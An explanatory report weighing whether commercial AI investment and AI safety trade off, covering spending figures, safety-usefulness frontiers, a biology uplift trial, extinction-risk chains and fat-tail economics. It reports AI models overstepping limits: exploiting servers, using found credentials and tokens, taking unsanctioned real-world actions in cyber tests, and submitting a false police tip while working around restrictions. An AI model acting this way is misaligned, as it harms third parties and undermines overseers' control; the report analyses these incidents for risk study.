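# Whether Commercial AI Investment and AI Safety Trade Off If Most Serious Risks Are Rare Cases

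## The argument and its terms

Commercial AI investment is the private money that companies spend to build, improve and sell artificial intelligence, including on data centres, model training and products. AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from doing serious harm. That harm may come from misuse, when a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, or from loss of control, when a system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct. Researchers, investors and governments disagree about whether the two trade off, meaning that more of one requires less of the other. A common answer, the compatibility argument, is that they hardly trade off, because nearly all use of AI is harmless and only a few avoidable cases could end in catastrophe.

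Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, addresses both commercial investment and AI safety in its prospectus, the filing a US company makes before it first sells shares to the public. The prospectus was published on October 26, 2026. Revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over twelve months. Usage-based payments make up 80% of revenue, so Anthropic loses a small sale each time Claude refuses a request.

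In the same filing, Anthropic warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company mentions cyberattacks, misuse in biology, and autonomous systems that do harm at scale with no human involved. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage. Risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The founders nonetheless tell prospective shareholders that the company exists in large part to "help the world realize AI’s benefits and avoid its dangers". For Anthropic, the question of this report is whether it can keep nearly all of those sales and still avoid the catastrophe.

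### The scale of the investment

Anthropic's revenue is small compared with the sums now going into equipment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up five companies' capital spending plans for 2026 and got a total of up to $828 billion, compared with the roughly $1 trillion a year the United States spends on defence. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet at most $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta at most $145 billion, while SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, may spend up to $88 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the total without SpaceX at $720–740 billion and found that the four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year before. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the year's figure at nearly three times the level of two years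 ago. These totals cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, so they somewhat overstate spending on AI.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on leases, buildings, energy and equipment, some of it over decades, the Arabic business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reports in *Big Tech Companies Allocate $3 Trillion to AI Spending*. Goldman Sachs expects the world to spend over $7 trillion on scaling AI within five years. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites this figure as the reason speed is rewarded more than caution.

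The companies owe much of this money whether or not the models sell. One of Anthropic's equipment leases comes to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and some of its contracts require it to pay for capacity it does not use. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count spent more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Investors in that position want revenue soon, and they will scrutinize any precaution that reduces or delays it.

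### Five premises

Set out in full, the compatibility argument runs as follows.

1. Serious harm comes from a few cases.
2. Developers can separate those cases from the valuable ones.
3. Doing so costs little.
4. The companies that invest in AI will pay that cost.
5. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after these precautions, is small enough to accept.

Therefore society can have the benefits of AI and its safety together.

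The conclusion needs all five premises. Dangerous requests could be one in a million and still look exactly like a vaccine researcher's. A company in a close race could decline to run even an excellent filter. The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Tests on models can help to establish whether the dangerous cases are few, separable and cheap to avoid. Whether companies will pay to avoid them depends on incentives. How much risk some people may impose on others is partly a moral question that no test will settle.

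### Four meanings of "tail case"

A tail case is a rare case at the extreme of a range. People who say that AI's dangers are tail cases may have any of four ranges in mind, and the right precaution depends on which range they mean.

**Rare uses.** Almost everything people ask of a model is harmless, so the precaution is to treat the tiny dangerous share differently. A classifier, which is a model that screens requests or answers and flags those that seem dangerous, can block that share, or the developer can send it to a slower, more carefully vetted system. *can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the share of tasks with catastrophic risk below 1% and argues that even very expensive treatment is affordable at that level. Suppose that 1,000 actions cost $1 each and one of them needs a safeguard that makes it 100 times as expensive. The bill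 rises from $1,000 to $1,099, or about 10%. The result depends heavily on the share, though. If ten of the 1,000 actions need the safeguard, which is the 1% that the essay takes as its ceiling, the bill nearly doubles to $1,990.

**The most capable systems.** The claim here is that most AI products run on models too weak to help cause a catastrophe, and that the danger comes from a few frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The precaution applies to the model itself, before the public can use it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for laws of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee. These laws would not affect a company that sells a small model for sorting invoices.

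**Improbable outcomes.** On this reading, any use of a capable model, even a routine one, carries a small chance of going badly wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which request will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One of them used a password it had discovered to get administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. No malicious customer was involved, so filtering out malicious customers would not have helped. The precautions that help here apply to all use: better training, monitoring, and limits on what a system can reach. There is also little agreement that the worst outcomes are improbable. Nolan reports that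 Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

The danger may be concentrated in a short period, such as the months or years when AI systems become able to improve their successors but researchers do not yet know how to control the results. Developers could then slow down during that period and speed up again afterward. Amodei writes of "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" and wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable model to enhance the next one. How much companies give up by slowing down depends on how long the dangerous period lasts.

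Evidence for one reading does not support another. A company might prove that only one request in 100,000 is dangerous and still not know how often an autonomous agent will misbehave on the other 99,999. A temporary slowdown in training does little to stop criminals from misusing a model already on sale.

### Four kinds of trade-off

"Costs little" is just as ambiguous. An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of a safe system over an unsafe one. The researcher Jan Leike distinguished three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT.

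The tax can be a loss of performance, where the safer model does some tasks worse or turns away some legitimate customers. Leike proposes measuring this loss by the extra computing needed to bring the safer model back up to the old standard. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. His example of a commercial penalty is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He points out that the products also differed in other ways, so the limits may not be the reason.

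Safeguards also take money and staff. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A safeguard that raised that bill by a tenth would have cost about $0.9 billion and more than doubled the company's operating loss of $693 million. Anthropic could afford this, since it has $131 billion in cash according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Computing power is harder to get. The company has at times asked cloud providers for more than they were willing to supply, and during such a shortage, chips used to check answers are not available to produce them.

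*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) contains a simple economic model of this choice. A developer has an amount X of one input, such as computing power, and splits it into X<sub>s</sub> for safety and X<sub>p</sub> for performance. Performance p rises with X<sub>p</sub>. Safety is proportional to

X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> · p<sup>−θ</sup>

where α measures how well safety responds to extra input and θ measures how much harder it becomes as performance rises. If θ is zero, a more capable model is no more expensive to make safe. If α and θ are both 0.5, a developer that doubles performance must also double its safety input merely to stay as safe as before. So a precaution that is cheap for this year's model need not be cheap for next year's, and the third premise could be true now and false later.

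Precautions also take time, which extra money cannot always reduce. Leike recalls that OpenAI first needed about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions, and later about three, because it could reuse data and code. Delay also costs money when lease payments continue. Spread evenly, the $125.2 billion lease comes to about $480 million a week, which Anthropic would lose for each week a precaution left all of that equipment idle. In practice, it would use the machines for other work and lose less.

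The last kind of trade-off is in human welfare, which company accounts don't record. Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, argues in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* that excessive caution has stunted nuclear power and delayed lifesaving medical treatments. If AI would have found a drug a year sooner, the delay harms the patients who die in that year. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction that its price leaves out. The victims of a catastrophe would also be outside the transaction. A precaution may therefore look expensive to the company but do everyone else more good than harm, or look inexpensive to the company but do everyone else more harm than good.

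### The safety-usefulness frontier

*There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* offers a general reason to expect some trade-off. For almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is another agent that achieves more of it unsafely. A developer that rules out the unsafe agents has fewer to choose from. This does not establish how much the developer loses, but the safety-usefulness frontier helps describe that loss. The frontier is the line through the best available level of safety at each level of usefulness.

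Imagine a model that yields 100 units of value a year and carries a yearly risk of 10 in 1,000 of contributing to a catastrophe. Its developer has three possible precautions. A filter on dangerous biology requests costs 1 unit and removes 4 in 1,000 of the risk. Monitoring of long autonomous tasks costs 4 units and removes 3 in 1,000. A delay of several months costs 20 units and removes 2 in 1,000. If the effects simply add up, the main choices are these:

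| Precautions | Usefulness | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 in 1,000 |
| Filter | 99 | 6 in 1,000 |
| Filter and monitoring | 95 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Filter, monitoring and delay | 75 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Delay alone | 80 | 8 in 1,000 |

Delay alone lies inside the frontier, since the filter alone is both safer and more useful. The other four combinations lie on it.

Buck Shlegeris describes two ways to make such a developer safer in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. One is to move it along the frontier by raising its safety budget, the amount of usefulness it is willing to give up. With a budget of 1 unit, the developer uses only the filter. With 5, it adds the monitoring, which cuts the risk from 6 to 3 in 1,000. The other way is to push the frontier outward with better technology. If engineers reduce the usefulness lost to monitoring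 from 4 units to 1, a developer with a budget of 2 units can use both measures instead of only the filter. Its risk halves, although it is no more willing to give up usefulness than before.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind aims to ease the trade-off between safety and performance, and its researchers hope that some design choices will improve both. Their example is a model that reasons in written steps before it answers, which improves the answers and makes the model easier to oversee. Such gains may not last, since Mills found that by September 2026 leading models were showing less of how they reach their answers.

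In these terms, the compatibility argument is a claim about the shape of the frontier. Its defenders expect something like the table, where giving up the first 5 units of usefulness removes 70% of the risk and giving up the next 20 removes only another 20%. A sensible developer would stop after the monitoring. The shape of the frontier does not settle whether the rest of the world should accept the remaining risk of 3 in 1,000 every year, which is the subject of the fifth premise.

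Better technology can also fail to make anyone safer. A developer with cheap monitoring may decide that it can release a more autonomous model, which returns the risk to its previous level. *notes on risk compensation* discusses cases in which such behaviour offsets part of a safety gain, all of it, or more than all of it. Shlegeris adds that the argument assumes a developer that buys the most effective precautions first. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will buy whatever satisfies them. If they insist on a delay because it is easy to verify, the company may choose the option in the bottom row of the table and pay 20 units for less safety than the filter provides for one.

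### Who holds which view

Amodei defends the most ambitious form of the compatibility argument. He rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, and writes of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He relies on what he calls a Race to the Top to explain why companies would make sacrifices for safety. When one company adopts a responsible practice, recruits and customers come to expect it, and rivals copy it. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and he now wants the whole industry to slow down, though not to stop. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviewed the prospectus a month earlier, thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic has since delayed a large training run by six weeks, which is at least some evidence that it is willing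 to make them.

Crawford's version, which he calls solutionism, depends less on danger being rare. He asks people who favour technology to acknowledge its risks and solve them, and to regard safety as part of progress. Early cars had no seat belts and early X-ray machines had no shielding, and engineers fixed both. But he acknowledges that in those cases people had to die before the safety measures arrived. He replies that societies now test new drugs and vehicles in advance and can do the same with AI. That is true of harms that a test can reveal, but a catastrophe on the scale that Anthropic describes would leave little room to learn from the first accident.

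The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the argument because of what it thinks safety would require. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) agrees with Amodei that choices matter and supports several of his proposals, but holds that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably needed too, and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to seek one. The group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Mills that he does not believe companies can scale AI safely at all. Both positions are compatible with almost all present use being harmless. Shlegeris expects companies to run a risk of AI takeover of roughly 10% or 20% a year, and thinks governments that shared this estimate would take far more drastic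 action than setting a limit on the risk.

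## Are the serious risks confined to a few cases?

The first premise of the compatibility argument, that serious harm comes from a few cases, is most plausible for misuse. Even critics who want a pause can accept that people mostly use AI models to write, program, look things up and process documents. To cause a catastrophe with a model's help, someone has to intend it and then carry out a difficult task. Developers worry most about biology, where a person who could build a dangerous virus might start an epidemic, and about cyberattacks, where one intruder can break into many systems at once. Few people have the skills for either, and dangerous users will remain few as long as models do not supply those skills to everyone else.

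### The skills that misuse requires

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models supply the biological skills. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

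Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were to keep human cells growing, to assemble specified pieces of DNA, and to produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

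In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It helped less with DNA assembly because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

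This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Its power was that low because few people in either group finished, whereas Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of that summer probably did not triple a novice's chances, but they could have doubled them. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

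It is unclear how far the result applies to later models. The newest one in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended, so the figures mostly describe models from the first half of 2025. Some obstacles were faults in the models, such as wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already make fewer of these errors. Other obstacles were physical, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A better model helps less with these, though it might help somewhat, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at.

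The trial was also easier than a real attack in some respects, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But it tested only novices. Trained biologists can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so they may gain more from the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, but the results do show that in 2025 there was a real skill barrier in biology and chatbots had not removed it.

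The barrier is lower for cyberattacks. A model can only advise a person doing laboratory work, but it can carry out an attack on a computer network itself, so a user's lack of skill offers less protection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyberattack were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If a model can do that without being asked, a malicious customer may need little more than access to it, which makes the safeguards examined in a later section very important.

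### Failures during routine work

Those runs were tests of hacking, but several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) arose in ordinary tasks, which makes them harder to reconcile with the premise.

In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The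 tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached an investigator. Anthropic did not discover the tip for more than two months.

Other cases involved more skill. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5, while helping a researcher with statistics, found an access token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search a database that the agency charges for. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, it found a flaw in the university's software and used it to run commands on the server.

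Anthropic attributes most of these actions to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Nobody in these cases had asked for anything harmful.

Whether such failures are rare depends on what one counts. After models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of evaluations, training and other activity. It found four incidents of that severity, or about one in 120 million, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But most of those transcripts gave the model little opportunity for a break-in. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have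 had internet access found three of the four, or one in 47,000. In the British test, where the internet was certainly available, the rate of unsanctioned actions was about one in five, though that test also counted less severe actions. None of these rates measures use by paying customers. Anthropic considers its four severe incidents "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", because ordinary users do not instruct Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

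No rate exists for the milder failures in October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic published neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed. The nearest figure is for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's documentation for that model, reports that fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses circumvented a restriction.

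That sounds negligible, but an agent may produce hundreds of responses in the course of one task. If each had exactly a one in 10,000 chance of circumventing a restriction, a task with 500 responses would have a chance of

1 − 0.9999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 4.9%

of containing at least one circumvention. The true figure is probably lower, since one in 10,000 is a ceiling and failures tend to cluster in the same few tasks. Still, an event can be very rare per response and fairly common per working day.

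These failures are therefore tail cases only in that they are improbable. Obstacles set them off, and routine work is full of obstacles, so the failures do not belong to a recognisable class of dangerous requests. They were not limited to the most capable models either, since the false tip came from Haiku. Anthropic accordingly switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including the great majority in which nothing had gone wrong, until it could confirm that its new monitoring works. The monitoring blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tested it on them, which is encouraging but is little evidence that it would block failures nobody has found yet.

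None of this came close to a catastrophe. A defender of the premise can fairly reply that a spam tip and an unpaid fee are not serious harm, and that models fail seriously only when someone directs them to attack something. That reply holds as long as companies limit what routine agents can reach. The same workaround could do far more damage if an agent had access to a hospital's records or a power company's controls.

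### A chain of assumptions

The most serious harm anyone attributes to AI is human extinction. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank on technology policy, argues in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (September 2026) that it would take a long sequence of events, all of which must happen:

1. An AI system becomes vastly more capable than today's.
2. It acquires objectives that conflict with human interests.
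3. It gains enough autonomy and resources to pursue them.
4. People fail to detect or contain it.
5. It overcomes the technical, institutional and physical obstacles that remain.

Castro writes that researchers have shown parts of this sequence in controlled settings, but that there is little evidence the whole sequence will happen in the real world.

In a risk of this form, the disaster requires every step, so its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. At 80% each, it is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. Reasonable people disagree about every step within this range, so their answers can vary from unlikely to alarming. The result also depends on how many steps the story is divided into. Someone who split each of Castro's steps in two and again assigned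 50% to each would get about 0.1%, without having learned anything new about AI.

Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent, meaning that one makes the next neither more nor less likely. They probably are not. A system that is vastly more capable will also be better at acquiring resources and at hiding from its overseers. Suppose nobody knows whether advanced AI is hard or easy to control, and the odds are even. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, 10%. Each step then has a 50% chance on average, exactly as before, but the chance of all five is

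½ × 0.9<sup>5</sup> + ½ × 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 30%

which is almost ten times the 3% that independence gives. Dependence can also lower the risk. An early failure might alarm governments and companies into much stricter containment, which would make the later steps less likely. Castro adds that a more capable AI could be better at recognising dangerous actions and following constraints, in which case progress on the first step would work against the second.

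Risks can also be disjunctive, meaning any one of several routes is enough to cause disaster. Castro's chain describes a single system, but several companies build frontier models and replace them often. If ten systems each carried an independent 3% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 26%. Here a shared cause lowers the total, and if all ten systems had the same flaw or none did, the chance would stay at 3%.

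Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Castro reports this estimate but objects that there is "no empirical basis" for any such number. No AI has ever done anything of the kind, so there is no frequency to calculate, and no model converts today's capabilities into a probability of extinction. He compares the warnings with earlier fears that self-replicating nanomachines would consume the world or that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole.

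Castro is right that Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement and not a measurement, but the lack of data is equally a problem for anyone who puts the chance near zero. The collider comparison is also imperfect, because physicists knew that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm. No such record exists for machines more capable than people. A figure of 10% also doesn't require extravagant assumptions, since five steps at 63% each give about 10% even if the steps are independent.

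The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence on individual steps. When Anthropic altered one of its transcripts to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. People were also slow to notice the incidents, and Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth severe one. But the models in those four incidents never tried to hide their actions or coordinate with other copies. They pursued nothing beyond the exercise they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop it. That is evidence of systems that overstep limits in pursuit of a task, rather than systems with objectives of their own. It should raise one's estimate for the fourth step more than for the second. The next section discusses whether a risk of 3% or 10% would count as small.

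### Harms with no distinct cases

Castro's sequence needs a system whose objectives conflict with human interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs no such system, no malicious user and no sudden jump in capability.

They first observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because both depend on people to function. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, so both have reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens. Wages fall as a share of income, and households have less influence over what the economy produces. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less need to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain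 from the change can spend part of their profits on influencing the rules, which makes the change harder for voters to reverse. At the extreme, people can no longer meet even their basic needs.

This could happen during a boom. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. AI then doubles output to 200 while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%. Workers still receive 60 units, but the owners of capital now receive 140 instead of 40. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep their standard of living but lose influence over where resources go. If labour's share fell to 10%, workers would receive only 20 units. Unless governments redistributed income, many would then face absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy.

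No single use of AI in this story is dangerous. When a company hands its bookkeeping to a model, a classifier has nothing to flag, and that remains true if a million more companies do the same. The harm comes from the same uses that make AI valuable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the risk management therefore has to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and in whether people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each model with its designers' intentions would not be enough either, since every model in the story could be doing exactly what its owner wants.

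Job loss and concentration of power can also do serious harm well short of extinction. Workers have leverage over their employers because they can strike or resign. When a model can replace them, that leverage passes to the model's owners. Kulveit and colleagues think the usual debate focuses too much on a small group of people taking control. They think much power may pass to AI systems themselves, because the systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely.

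Scholars who regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, reply that ordinary institutions can handle harms of this sort. In their view, a technology changes society when organisations adopt it, and adoption takes decades. American factories had electric power for nearly forty years before it did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. During a transition that slow, people can move into new jobs, many of which will consist of directing and checking AI systems. Regulators can respond to problems as they appear, as they did when they introduced new curbs on automated trading after the US stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. These scholars expect AI to cause harms such as inequality, as earlier technologies did. They think drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence could make such harms worse.

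This reply could save the compatibility argument's conclusion but not its first premise, since on this view some serious harms do come from widespread, legitimate use. Tax law, labour law and competition policy would address those harms instead of AI developers' filters. Society might then have both the benefits and reasonable safety, with the cost falling on public budgets instead of being included in the price of a model.

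The disagreement is largely about speed and competition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption could fail, because if households had much less to spend, AI companies would lose customers and perhaps the money for their next models. Kulveit and colleagues allow for an economy that needs few human customers, in which most activity serves AI operations such as building more computing infrastructure, but such an economy is a long way from today's.

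They have a stronger answer on human oversight. The normal-technology view relies on people staying in charge of AI systems at work, and competition may penalise firms that keep people in charge. Suppose two firms use the same model to choose suppliers and set prices. One has its managers approve each decision, which takes a day, and the other lets the model act at once. If the model's decisions are usually good, the cautious firm loses business to its rival every day, and its managers will be under pressure to stop checking long before anything visibly goes wrong. A law requiring both firms to check decisions would remove the disadvantage, at least within one country.

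## Does a low probability make a risk small?

If the chance of human extinction from AI is 3% or 10%, as discussed above, extinction will probably not happen. That does not make the risk small, because the size of a risk also depends on how much people stand to lose. The usual way to combine probability and loss is to calculate the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

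Suppose a company gives an AI agent 1,000 jobs. In 999 of them the agent makes small mistakes that cost $1,000 to put right. In the other it wipes a client's records, which costs $9 million. The expected loss per job is

0.999 × $1,000 + 0.001 × $9,000,000 ≈ $10,000

and the one bad job accounts for 90% of it. A manager who judges the agent by a typical job will underestimate its average cost tenfold. Experience may not correct the mistake soon, because if each job carries a one in 1,000 chance of such a wipe, there is a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500 jobs. Halving the cost of the everyday mistakes would save about $500 a job, while halving the chance of a wipe would save $4,500.

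So the observation that 99.9% of AI use is harmless can be perfectly true and still reveal little about expected loss.

### Thin and fat tails

How much the rare cases matter depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. In a thin-tailed distribution, it falls exponentially or faster. Human height is an example, and nobody is three times as tall as the average. Probability falls much more slowly in a fat-tailed distribution, such as that of earthquakes, so extreme cases occur. If earthquakes were distributed like height, the one that struck Japan in March 2011 would have been as surprising as a 20-foot-tall woman, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*.

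In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman compared thin-tailed and fat-tailed curves using climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. He fitted one of each to the same two probabilities: a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

| Warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
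|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 7 in 10 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 3 in 10 billion | 0.8% |

The curves are similar for ordinary outcomes, so data on those outcomes would hardly help anyone choose between them, but at 10°C they differ by a factor of 20,000.

In the fat-tailed column, warming of 12°C is roughly eight times less likely than warming of 6°C, and each further doubling reduces the probability by the same factor. If damage grows less than eightfold with each doubling, larger warmings add less and less to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If damage grows more than eightfold, each doubling adds more than the last, and the total has no limit. With the thin tail, 12°C is almost 70 million times less likely than 6°C, and hardly any damage could grow fast enough to offset that.

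### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that some risks have a fat tail only because we don't know enough about them. The important unknown is how far outcomes tend to fall from the average.

For example, suppose losses follow a normal curve, a thin-tailed bell shape, centred on zero, and its spread is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A loss of 10 or more is practically impossible if the spread is 1 and has a chance of about 1 in 2,300 if it is 3. The overall chance is therefore about 1 in 4,700. Assuming the average spread of 2 would instead give a chance of 1 in 3.5 million. Accounting for uncertainty about the spread makes the estimated chance of the extreme loss about 750 times as high.

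With only two possible spreads, the tail is still thin. Weitzman allowed every positive spread, treating large ones as unlikely but possible. He let C be what people will have to live on about two centuries from now, with today's level set at 1, and y be its logarithm, so a catastrophe is a very large negative y. People must infer the spread from n past observations and some prior knowledge, whose strength he called k. Averaging over all possible spreads gives a curve whose tail shrinks only in proportion to |y|<sup>−(n+k)</sup>. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as a normal curve's.

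The other half of the argument concerns what a loss means to the people who suffer it. An extra unit of consumption matters more to the poor. Weitzman used a standard formula in which its value is C<sup>−η</sup>, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a person with half of today's consumption values an extra unit four times as much. Written in terms of y, that value is e<sup>−ηy</sup>, which grows exponentially as y falls. To find what a guaranteed unit of future consumption is worth today, one multiplies value by probability and adds up over all outcomes:

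e<sup>−ηy</sup> × |y|<sup>−(n+k)</sup>

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is infinite. If η is above 1, the expected loss of welfare is infinite as well. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means society should be willing to make almost any sacrifice to secure something for the worst futures, however improbable.

### Nordhaus's conditions and Weitzman's answer

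William Nordhaus of Yale, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only under "limited" conditions (Nordhaus, 2011). He found no universal rule for when weighing costs against benefits stops working. He explains his reasoning in a draft from the year before, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010).

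Weitzman's formula requires welfare to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, which Nordhaus thinks is absurd. If it cost $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy humanity, the formula implies that society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 10<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. Real societies behave differently. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs has about a one in 100 million chance of striking in any year, and the United States was spending about $4 million a year on tracking the threat, Chicago Policy Review reports.

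The tail must also be fat enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the theorem holds only if risk aversion is greater than one plus a number that describes how quickly the tail thins out. He estimated that number from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries since 1950, the worst being Liberia's loss of 89% during its civil wars. His estimates, including some from a second set of countries, ran from about 2.3 to 4.5. At a value of 3, the theorem would require risk aversion of at least 4, which is more than economists normally observe. This is useful evidence about national disasters, but all of these countries could still trade with the rest of the world and receive its aid, and the data don't include a collapse of the whole world economy.

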